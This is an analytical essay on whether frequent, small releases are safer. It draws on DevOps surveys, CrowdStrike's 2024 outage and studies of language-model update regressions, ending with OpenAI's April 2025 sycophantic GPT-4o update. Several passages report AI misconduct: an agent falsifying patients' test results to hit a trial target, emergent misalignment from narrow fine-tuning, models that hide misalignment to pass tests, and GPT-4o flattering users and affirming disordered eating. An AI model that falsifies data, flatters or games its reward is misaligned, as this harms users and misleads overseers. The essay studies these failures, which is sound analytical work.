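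The table gives the change failure rates that respondents reported in four editions.

| Edition | Fastest group | Groups in between | Slowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0–15% | 0–15% | 46–60% |
| 2021 | 0–15% | Higher than in 2019 | 16–30% |
| 2022 | 0–15% | 16–30% | 46–60% |
| 2024 | 5% | 20% and 10% | 40% |

No group does better than the fastest one in any of these years. But the slowest group's rate more than halves between 2019 and 2021, then more than doubles a year later. Slow teams are unlikely to have improved and relapsed that quickly. The swings probably have more to do with who answered the survey and how the researchers divided teams into groups.

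These failure rates are also per release, not per year. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2021* converts its ranges into single figures, which allows a rough annual comparison. It lists the fastest teams at 1,460 releases a year, of which 7.5% fail, and the slowest at 1.5 releases a year, of which 23% fail. At those rates, the fastest teams would have about 110 failed releases a year, and the slowest about one every three years.

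The fast teams lose less time to failures overall only because they recover from each one so quickly. They reported restoring service in less than an hour, so their 110 failures a year add up to at most 110 hours. DORA uses 6,570 hours as the slow teams' recovery time for each failure, which gives them about 2,270 hours a year. The answers behind this twentyfold difference are very rough. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that, until DORA changed the recovery question in 2023, it also covered failures unrelated to releases, such as a data-centre outage. The fast and slow teams also probably didn't make the same total amount of change. Still, if frequent releases did reduce harm at these companies, the reason is much more likely to be quick repair than fewer failures.

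### When speed and stability came apart

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, recalls that the change failure rate did not fit with the other three measures in the first study, in 2014. A year later the researchers found that the best teams did well on both speed and stability. In 2016 medium performers had a higher change failure rate than low performers, according to the analyst firm RedMonk.

DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* found no group of teams that performed well enough to be called elite. It also grouped teams in a second way that considered how well their services met users' expectations. Two of these groups released equally often, between once a week and once a month, and had the same lead time, but one reported that 31–45% of its changes failed and the other 0–15%. Release frequency cannot explain this difference. DORA suggests that the first group may have been exploring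 what to build, while the second was improving products that customers already liked. The second group was also the largest, with 34% of respondents, and its failure rate was in the same range as that of teams releasing several times a day.

The clearest reversal came two years later, in DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024). Teams that released between once a day and once a week had a failure rate of 20%, compared with 10% for teams that released between once a week and once a month. At those rates, a team releasing twice a week would have about 21 failures a year, while a team releasing twice a month would have two or three. Both groups reported recovering in less than a day, so faster repair did not obviously make up for the extra failures. DORA still called the faster group "high" performers and the slower group "medium", but acknowledged that there may be no universal answer to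 which is doing better.

The same edition looked at AI coding tools. A 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in stability and a 1.5% fall in speed, even though respondents reported better code and quicker reviews. DORA hypothesized that programmers who can write more code in the same time may be putting more of it into each change, but it had no measurements showing that changes had grown. Its earlier research had linked larger changes to more failures.

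Company records have since supported part of it. LinearB, which sells software for measuring programmers' productivity, studied 2.7 million proposed code changes at 253 organisations. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish report on the study, says that large changes made with AI were 2.6 times the size of large changes made without it, but gives no figures for how many of them failed in use. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026 and reports that success rates on the main copy of teams' code had recovered from a five-year low. Those runs mostly catch faults before users meet them, so they are only indirect evidence about harm.

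DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that greater use of AI was now associated with higher speed but still with lower stability. The researchers found no evidence that AI use reduced the damage associated with instability, although some people argue that the trade is acceptable because faster teams can also repair their mistakes faster. Unstable teams still reported worse products and more burnout. Harvey told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see speed improve first, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

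Another DORA report, published in 2026, covers the financial return from AI coding. According to the summary in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), testing and approval become bottlenecks when individual programmers produce code much faster, and companies have to expand both to keep up. A team that doesn't expand them is in much the same position as an AI developer that releases models more often on a fixed testing budget.

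The 2025 edition also replaced the ranking from low to elite with seven types of team. Two types, making up 40% of respondents, were both fast and stable, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth". Its evidence does show that teams can have both. But another 15% of respondents belonged to teams that released slowly, had few failures and made good products, so a team can also be stable without being fast. DORA gives another type as an example of the danger of "speed without stability", even though it describes those teams as slow as well as unstable.

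### The FCA's million changes

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, published a review in 2021 that relied much more on companies' own records. It collected 18 measures from each of 23 firms: eight wholesale firms, eight retail firms and seven insurers. The review covered more than a million changes that firms made to their live systems in 2019. The FCA scored each firm on the number of incidents per change, their severity, how long they lasted and whether customers noticed, and then looked for what the high scorers had in common. Firms with smaller and more frequent releases did better than firms with long release cycles.

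The review also found that the nearly 68,000 changes that firms classed as major caused about 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8%, compared with 1.6% for all changes. People from the firms attributed the difference to the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts. The difference remained even though major changes received extra scrutiny. Firms usually sent them to an approval board, but these boards approved more than 90% of the changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year.

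However, major changes accounted for only 19% of the 13,767 incidents in the review. The other 11,167 came from changes not classed as major. A firm that focused only on its largest releases would have ignored the source of most of its incidents. The review doesn't report severity separately for major changes, so they may have caused more than a fifth of the harm.

The same figures give a rough idea of what splitting a major change might do. If 13,767 incidents are 1.6% of all changes, there were about 860,000 changes, and the non-major ones had an incident rate of about 1.4%. Suppose a firm splits a major change into parts that are each as risky as the average non-major change. It can expect 0.028 incidents from two parts, 0.042 from three and 0.14 from ten, compared with 0.038 if it doesn't split the change. Splitting a change into many parts would therefore produce more incidents, unless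 each part was much safer than the average non-major change. It might still do less harm if each incident was less serious or easier to repair.

This calculation counts major changes as large ones, but the FCA defines them as changes that a firm considers high-risk or high-impact, so some may have been small edits to critical systems. Firms would expect major changes to fail more often whatever their size.

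However, firms that described more of their software development as DevOps, which usually involves frequent releases, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA warns that its sample was too small to support a firm conclusion about this. The finding in favour of frequent releases deserves the same caution because it comes from the same 23 firms, although the review doesn't repeat the warning there.

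The page's incident totals for the same period are also inconsistent, with 13,767 in the main text and "nearly 20,000" in the description of methods. Four additional firms supplied complete logs, which may explain the gap, but this isn't stated in the review. If 20,000 is the right total and the number of incidents caused by major changes is the same, those changes caused only 13% of incidents.

### Firefox, Facebook and OANDA

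The web browser Firefox offers some evidence of what happens when one organisation changes its release schedule, which a comparison between firms cannot show. Its maker, Mozilla, released a major version about once a year until 2011, when it switched to one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compares versions from before and after the switch, using crash reports and bug records.

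The results were mixed. Users did not encounter significantly more bugs after a release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the browser tended to crash sooner after people started using it. In a longer study in 2015, the researchers asked people at Mozilla about these findings. They concluded that the findings were partly explained by developers having more work combining changes and passing harder bugs on to later versions. A fast schedule makes it easier to postpone a difficult repair because the next release is only six weeks away.

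In *Rapid Releases and Patch Backouts*, Souza, Chavez and Bittencourt (2015) studied how often Mozilla's developers withdrew a change from the browser's code after adding it. They did so more often under the rapid schedule. However, Mozilla had also changed how it combined and tested code, with engineers watching the automated tests and quickly removing anything that broke them. The higher rate may therefore reflect better detection at least as much as poorer work, and a count of withdrawals is not enough to distinguish between them. Changes withdrawn before release also do no harm to users.

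Mozilla's switch to six-week releases also changed how Firefox was tested. Each new version now spent several weeks in each of a series of test editions, with a larger audience at each step, before it reached ordinary users. Several versions were in testing at once, so each could be tested for longer than six weeks. Firefox is therefore evidence about frequent releases combined with a staged rollout, and it doesn't show what would have happened if Mozilla had sent the same versions straight to everyone.

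Facebook and OANDA, a currency-trading company, went much further. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (2016), by Savor, Douglas and colleagues, describes how both companies put many small changes into live use every day. Over the period studied, Facebook's engineering team grew about twentyfold and its code about fiftyfold, but neither developer productivity nor software quality fell. This is evidence that frequent changes can remain manageable as a company grows.

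The paper is weaker evidence that frequent releases are safer than rare ones, because both companies released continuously throughout and there was no slower period to compare with. Several of its authors had worked at one company or the other. The paper also credits supporting practices, including automated testing and gradual rollout, without which the same schedule might have gone badly.

### Does releasing more often cause the difference?

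Most of this research finds that organisations that release often do at least as well as those that release less often. There are three reasons to doubt that release frequency is the cause.

DORA relies on people's reports about their own teams. Few respondents will have calculated their failure rate before answering, and those proud of working on a modern, fast-moving team may guess too low. The FCA's records reduce this problem, although the firms still decided what to log as an incident. Self-reporting is also a problem for the findings on AI, where the same people estimate both how much they use the tools and how often their releases fail.

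Stability may also lead to frequent releases. A team whose changes rarely fail can release every day, while a team that breaks something with every second release will probably slow down. The 2022 edition of DORA similarly suggests that teams may change their pace to suit the state of their product.

Finally, other differences between firms could make releases both safer and more frequent. Among the firms in the FCA's review that released at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated the process of putting changes into use, and 89% built at least some of their software from small parts that they could release separately. These firms were also less likely to depend on old technology, which the review links to failed changes.

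A survey can link frequent releases to fewer failures even when release frequency has no effect. Suppose there are 100 teams with automated testing, whose changes fail 5% of the time, and 100 teams without it, whose changes fail 25% of the time. Release frequency doesn't affect either rate. If 80 of the teams with automated testing and 20 of the teams without it release weekly, the average failure rate among weekly teams is 9%. Among the remaining teams, which release quarterly, it is 21%. A survey would show that quarterly teams' changes failed more than twice as often, but a quarterly team that switched to weekly releases without adding automated testing would see no improvement.

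Defenders of frequent releases can reply that releasing often makes software more stable indirectly, by pushing teams to automate their tests. A team that releases twice a year can check everything by hand, but one that releases every day has to automate. This is plausible, and it fits Humble's insistence on automated testing. But the benefit depends on the team building the tests, and a company can speed up its releases without doing so. DORA's findings on AI coding may be an example, since speed rose in 2025 while stability fell.

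To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same teams over time, and ideally choose at random which teams released more often. DORA describes its survey as "a snapshot, not a video". In Firefox, the nearest thing here to a before-and-after test, bugs were fixed faster and crashes happened earlier, but the number of bugs did not clearly change. Even a perfect experiment on ordinary software would apply to AI assistants only if small changes to a model behave like small changes to code.

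### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. The update contained only data describing the kinds of suspicious activity Falcon should look for, with no new program code. Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total.

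CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when a new version of Falcon introduced a type of detection rule with 21 inputs but supplied only 20. This did no damage at first because the rules CrowdStrike issued in March and April accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon never read it. One of the rules in the July update required a specific value, so Falcon tried to read the missing input. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. An automated checker had approved the update because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

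The faulty code had therefore arrived in a larger release, and a tiny update triggered it five months later. Releasing the changes separately did not prevent them from interacting, because the July update still had to work with everything already on the machine. The update's small size didn't limit the damage either.

CrowdStrike already used a staged rollout for new versions of the Falcon program, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection covered the small data updates, which went to all customers at once. If 1% of the affected machines had received the file first, about 85,000 would have crashed. That would have been a serious failure, but someone would probably have noticed it before the other 8.4 million received the file.

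Responding quickly helped less than usual. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which would be very good by DORA's measures. But the rollback protected only machines that had not yet crashed. Many of the others could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to come back online.

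CrowdStrike's failure rate would also have looked excellent. Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company issued ten to twelve such updates a day. At ten a day, one failure in a year is about 0.03%, far below the 5% that DORA's best teams reported in 2024. But this rate counts a brief fault on one website the same as a worldwide outage. For a company that releases thousands of times a year, one very bad release can matter more than all the others together.

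Releasing updates less often would have left CrowdStrike's customers exposed for longer to new kinds of attack, which the updates help them detect. The company has since introduced staged rollouts for these updates and given customers more control over when they receive them. A two-hour first stage would have been longer than the 78 minutes the company took to withdraw the faulty file, but all other customers would have waited two more hours for the new detection rules.

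## Do small changes to a model have small effects?

CrowdStrike's engineers could trace the crashes to one missing input and supply it. Developers cannot repair a language model part by part, because it uses the same parameters for every subject. Training it to give warmer answers may also change its advice about drug doses, and nobody can tell whether it has by reading the new parameter values. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, concluded that unit tests, which check one part of a program at a time, are infeasible for such models.

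Correct behaviour is also harder to define for an AI model than for ordinary software. If a program should charge £5 to send a two-kilogram parcel, an engineer can write a test that checks for exactly £5 and run it after every edit. Nobody can write such a test for a good reply to someone who has just lost their job, because many different replies would be good and some bad ones read well. Most research on model updates therefore uses questions with known answers, so it measures lost knowledge and skill better than changes in tone or judgement.

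### Counting what breaks

A *negative flip* is a test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose a developer tests two versions on 1,000 questions, and the old version gets 700 right and the new one 720. This small net gain of 20 could come from 60 negative flips and 80 positive ones (700 − 60 + 80 = 720), in which case 140 answers changed.

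Researchers report negative flips as a share of all items or as a share of the items the old version got right. Here the first rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%, and the second is 60 in 700, or 8.6%. The second rate is the chance that an answer that used to be right is now wrong. The two rates differ most when the old version was weak. If it had got only 100 items right and the new version got 60 of those wrong, the first rate would still be 6% but the second would be 60%.

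### Retraining with nothing changed

The research began with image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of a program that names what is in a picture. The copies had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Each labelled 78.3% of the test pictures correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If each copy was right on about half of those, replacing one with the other would change about 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right.

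Xie and colleagues found the same thing in language tasks. They took BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on specific tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. They then repeated the fine-tuning, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On average over seven tasks, 4.3% of test items were negative flips, meaning the first model got them right and the second got them wrong. The rate ranged from 2% to 11% across tasks. Replacing BERT with a version three times the size produced an average of 4.6%, only slightly more than changing the seed did.

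Both experiments restarted training from an earlier version of the model instead of continuing from the one in use, so their results apply most directly to developers that repeat post-training for each update. Continuing from the current model probably changes it less and may make fewer correct answers wrong, but neither experiment measured this.

### A small gain and a small change

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared successive versions of open models, each fine-tuned for the same tasks. It found that more answers went from right to wrong when the gain in performance was smaller. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong. Moving from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and 3.1% of all answers went from right to wrong.

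Llama 2 was a new model, trained on more data and able to take in more text at once, so this result is not evidence against small updates. Llama 2's accuracy on this test hardly changed because its new mistakes nearly cancelled out its new successes. An exact copy of Llama 1 would also have shown no gain, but it would have made no new mistakes. The average score cannot distinguish between these two cases, so a developer cannot conclude that an update is minor because its test results barely change.

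| Change | Accuracy, old → new | Negative flips, all items | Negative flips, items the old version got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image program, new random start (Yan and colleagues) | 78.3% → 78.3% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT, new random seed (Xie and colleagues) | 84.6% → 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| BERT, three times the size (Xie and colleagues) | 84.6% → 86.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama 1 → Llama 2 (Echterhoff and colleagues) | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
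| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2 (Echterhoff and colleagues) | 69.8% → 78.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Phi 1 → Phi 1.5 (Echterhoff and colleagues) | 32.4% → 69.8% | 2.5% | 7.6% |

The last column divides the flip rate by the old version's accuracy. This matters for Phi 1, which had few right answers to lose. The three studies used different tests, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Even so, the size of the change is a poor guide to how many right answers became wrong.

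### Version updates in the August 2026 study

The most recent study of this kind, Sheng and Lu's *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), covers newer models and a wider range of tests. It examined five pairs of successive releases from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, plus one much bigger jump for comparison. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and those in the five main pairs had seven to nine billion parameters. The study ran six tests on each pair, two each in multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

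The new versions failed between 2.6% and 55.2% of the items that the old versions got right. The lowest figure was for Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on school arithmetic problems, and the highest was for Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 on harder mathematics. Anyone who judged risk by version number would have been misled, because the Mistral update was officially minor, while Qwen3, a new generation, failed only 5.2% of the items that Qwen2.5 got right on the same harder test.

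The highest rates probably exaggerate the problem. Mistral 0.2 solved fewer than one in ten of the harder problems, and some of its successes may have been luck. On one of the multiple-choice tests, most models scored little better than guessing, so a new version can easily lose correct answers just by guessing differently. The school arithmetic results are a better guide to routine work that a model can already do. In the three pairs where the old version solved roughly 80 to 90% of those problems, the new version failed 2.6%, 4.2% and 8.1% of the ones the old version had solved.

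Sheng and Lu also asked whether a developer could predict which answers would break. They tried several warning signs, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how differently the two versions rated the same text. No sign worked best for every task and update. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and easy mathematics, while comparing the versions helped more often with hard mathematics and code.

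They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This can repair negative flips, but it also loses correct answers that only the new model gives. In the three cases they tested with warning signs that compare versions, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points in one, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third. The old model can therefore serve as a partial backup, but the developer needs to know in advance which warning sign suits the update.

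### Narrow training with broad effects

Flips scattered across a test are less worrying than a change that pushes many answers in the same bad direction. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects too, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes that result and another example. After a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

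Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some test questions reveal much more misalignment than others, so a developer that checks only a few questions may miss it. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions would draw misaligned answers afterwards. That might eventually help developers choose what to test.

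Other work suggests the danger is limited. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models. Models usually learned the intended task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task. This is the best evidence here for small training steps, since it suggests that a little training can do much less damage than a lot. But the effect grew with model size, so the largest commercial assistants may be more vulnerable than the small models that researchers can afford to study.

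Researchers have also blocked the effect directly. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing one pattern of internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the researchers already knew how to produce and measure the fault. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews a wider range of remedies and finds that they generally reduce the problem without eliminating it. Some only hide it, so the model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when the context changes. Researchers still dispute the causes, and the measured rates depend heavily on who or what judges the answers.

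These experiments show that narrow training can have wide effects. A developer that trains a model only to write better code cannot assume that its medical advice is unchanged. The experiments do not show how often ordinary updates go wrong, because no sensible developer would deliberately train an assistant on reckless financial advice.

### Safety from one version to the next

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), an early study of changes to commercial models, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found both improvements and declines. When the models were asked whether a number was prime, telling GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its accuracy by 24.4% in March but made no difference in June. For GPT-3.5, the same instruction had no benefit in March but improved accuracy by 15.8% in June.

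On this measure, a change in a model's habitual answer can look like a gain or loss of mathematical skill, because a model that calls every number prime scores 100% on a list of primes and zero on a list of other numbers. The study reports results for primes and other numbers separately, which partly addresses this problem. GPT-4 may also have kept the skill but stopped following the instruction. Either way, the update would have been a regression for a user whose work relied on that instruction.

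Later studies compare the safety of successive named releases. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025; since updated with models from 2026) tested AI agents on 40 office and laboratory tasks in which breaking a rule made it easier to hit a target. One task required an agent to invite at least 50 patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 treated the test results of the other 25 patients on file as data errors and overwrote them so that everyone qualified.

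The researchers compared nine models with their predecessors. The rate of serious misconduct fell in five cases and rose in four. Only two of the differences were too large to be explained by chance, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40% in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5. Misconduct was clearly less severe in three of the other new models than in their predecessors. A panel of AI models judged all the results, with no human check. The tasks were deliberately tempting, so the rates are not estimates of how often these models misbehave in normal use.

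Results for computer security are more encouraging on average. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 380,800 programs written by 32 models. In all seven families, the newest models wrote working and secure code more often than the oldest. But the newest models from Google and OpenAI were worse at avoiding certain memory and arithmetic errors that earlier ones had handled. The researchers advise developers to compare versions on each type of weakness, because a better overall score can hide a regression.

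*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and also found fewer violations in later releases. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every later model had a lower violation rate than every earlier one. GPT models improved consistently on this test, whereas Li and colleagues found GPT-5.5 worse than GPT-5.1. The two studies may have tested different versions, but a model can also become safer in one kind of work and less safe in another.

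These three studies compare releases months apart. They show that a new version can be less safe than the old one, but they don't isolate the effect of a monthly adjustment made without changing the model's name.

### Reducing flips and what it costs

Developers can train a new version to make fewer "negative flips", which are wrong answers to items the old version got right. The usual method is distillation, in which the new model learns partly by imitating the old one. Yan and colleagues gave extra weight to the items that the old model had got right, and cut negative flips in one experiment from 6.4% to 2.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaging the answers of many models cut flips further, to 1.7%, but the combined models had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million. A company serving hundreds of millions of people would find that sixteenfold increase hard to justify.

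Xie and colleagues had more modest results with language. When only the random seed changed, distillation reduced average flips from 4.3% to 3.0%, although flips rose slightly on two of the seven tasks. A vote among five models reduced the average to 1.9%. When they moved to the larger BERT, distillation worked better than the vote.

Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small add-on that learns from both versions of a model. In the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, it cut flips on the language test from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy by more than six points. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. In the move from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it barely reduced flips in mathematics and lowered accuracy by three points. The add-on also has to be trained for each task, so it suits a company with one narrow use for a model better than the maker of a general assistant.

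Another drawback of imitation is that it preserves the old model's bad behaviour as well as the good, and the researchers warn that it could pass on old biases. A developer trying to make an assistant less flattering would have to decide which of its earlier answers to keep, and open-ended conversation has no set of correct answers to check them against.

### How large is the fixed risk?

The worked example of release schedules assumed a fixed risk of 0.5% per release, which is a 5% chance of a harmful candidate multiplied by a 10% chance that the checks miss it. The experiments with random seeds come closest to measuring that fixed risk, because they retrain a model without trying to change anything. They suggest that the risk is well above zero for updates that repeat part of the training.

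However, 4.3% of answers breaking does not mean a 4.3% chance of serious harm. Retraining with a new seed repairs about as many answers as it breaks. If the broken and repaired answers matter equally, total harm hardly changes, although people who had learned when to trust the model have to relearn it. Some new errors inside a system also never reach the user. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced the search component in systems that look up documents before answering. When the new component missed something useful that the old one had found, the final answer went from right to wrong only 15 to 21% of the time.

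The greater danger is that an update breaks something essential. Suppose an assistant has ten behaviours that must not fail, such as discouraging a user who plans to stop taking vital medicine. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of breaking when the developer retrains the model, the chance that at least one breaks is 4.9%, close to the 5% in the worked example. With a hundred such behaviours, the chance rises to 39%. The 0.5% figure assumes that essential behaviours are about nine times as stable as the average item in the BERT experiment.

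Essential behaviours may well be more stable than average, since developers train them heavily. Sheng and Lu found that flips in multiple-choice tests occurred mostly where the old model had little confidence in its answer. The pattern was weaker in mathematics and sometimes absent in programming, so high confidence only partly protects a behaviour from changing. A fixed chance of about 5% before checks is therefore plausible for a retrained model, but it could be several times higher or lower. Interactions between deliberate changes add to this chance, as when several improvements combined in GPT-4o in April 2025.

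These figures apply less well to edits of the system prompt or settings, which do not change the model's parameters. Such edits also carry some risk, which the flip studies do not measure. For example, Anthropic found that an instruction to keep answers short made Claude worse at coding.

A developer could measure its fixed risk by repeating its last update with a new random seed and running all its safety tests on both versions. Any difference would come from retraining alone. Each repetition would cost about as much as the original update, and a single one would probably miss rare failures. To distinguish a 5% risk from a 1% risk, the developer would need many repetitions or a very large set of tests.

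## What did the April 2025 GPT-4o update show?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT's users a retrained version of GPT-4o, the default model, under its existing name. Everyone had it by the next day, and people were soon sharing examples of it praising them absurdly. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of honest or useful answers. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations of what went wrong. Later that year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Outsiders therefore know unusually well how the company built, tested and approved this update.

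### Four days in April

Sam Altman announced on the Friday that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". In its release notes, OpenAI promised better use of memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Altman publicly acknowledged the problem before the weekend ended, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*.

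Late on Sunday night OpenAI edited the system prompt as a quick first fix. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The programmer Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed that removing the line about the user's vibe was part of the fix. On Monday 28 April the company began a full rollback, starting with free users. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

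Later research supports using the prompt edit only as a stopgap. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 conversations that invite flattery and 110 in which some validation is appropriate. A system prompt to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on the first group from 27.4% to 3.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. But every model became worse at supporting people who deserved it, and about half of these new failures were severe.

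Some of the April version's answers were silly. When a user asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea "has potential". Willison's favourite example was a Reddit post in which the model called a deliberately disgusting joke product "genius" and, according to the post's title, advised the user to put $30,000 into it. Other answers were more dangerous. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the model reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

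Many of these people were testing the model or joking, and nobody knows how many others asked similar questions sincerely. The update could have reached ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily users in the hundreds of millions. The episode lasted about three and a half days, according to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). If 200 million people used the new version on each of those days, total exposure was 700 million user-days.

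That exposure may have done most people little harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), chatbots that researchers had deliberately made more sycophantic did not polarise people's choices. However, this average result could hide serious effects on a few people.

### Why the model flattered

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

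Changes that pass their tests individually can fail together. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward signal scores an honest answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.12 towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.18 with one change and by 0.06 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, so reinforcement learning starts to make flattery more likely. A developer that tested each change alone, and even every pair, would see the honest answer score higher every time.

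Training on thumbs ratings is risky because the person giving the rating is also the person being flattered. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Votes on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots, suggest how strong this effect may be. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Voters may have had other reasons for preferring those answers, but training a model on such votes would reward enthusiasm.

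Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs ratings and used its predictions as a reward. He argues that reinforcement learning exploits whichever reward is easiest to raise, and that this one was probably too easy. A model can learn to praise every question more easily than it can improve at mathematics.

It is unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings was. Willison and Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, both believed the company was using them in this way for the first time. But in its first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. The April update may have changed how the company used the ratings, or how much they counted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own teams blamed the excessive weight they had given to exchanges users liked.

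Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it generally. Lambert points out that such features are very hard to test because the developer would have to invent enough users, each with their own history, to cover normal use.

### How the update passed the checks

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH internally, became the April update. It went through four kinds of checks.

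The first was *offline evaluation*, in which developers run a model on fixed sets of questions before anyone outside uses it. These sets covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and HH generally did well on them. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of the launch process. Testing for sycophancy was possible, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

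After the rollback, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. Much would have depended on the test's design. In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the model's first reply, so a test that scored only first replies would miss most of them. But the April version was so effusive that people could show the problem with a single exchange. Even a crude test would probably have detected a change, although OpenAI would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much.

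OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users, with some coverage of high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but it used those tests mainly to track progress. A model could pass all of these tests and still tell an ordinary user that a bad plan is brilliant, because that answer doesn't help a criminal and may contain no forbidden information.

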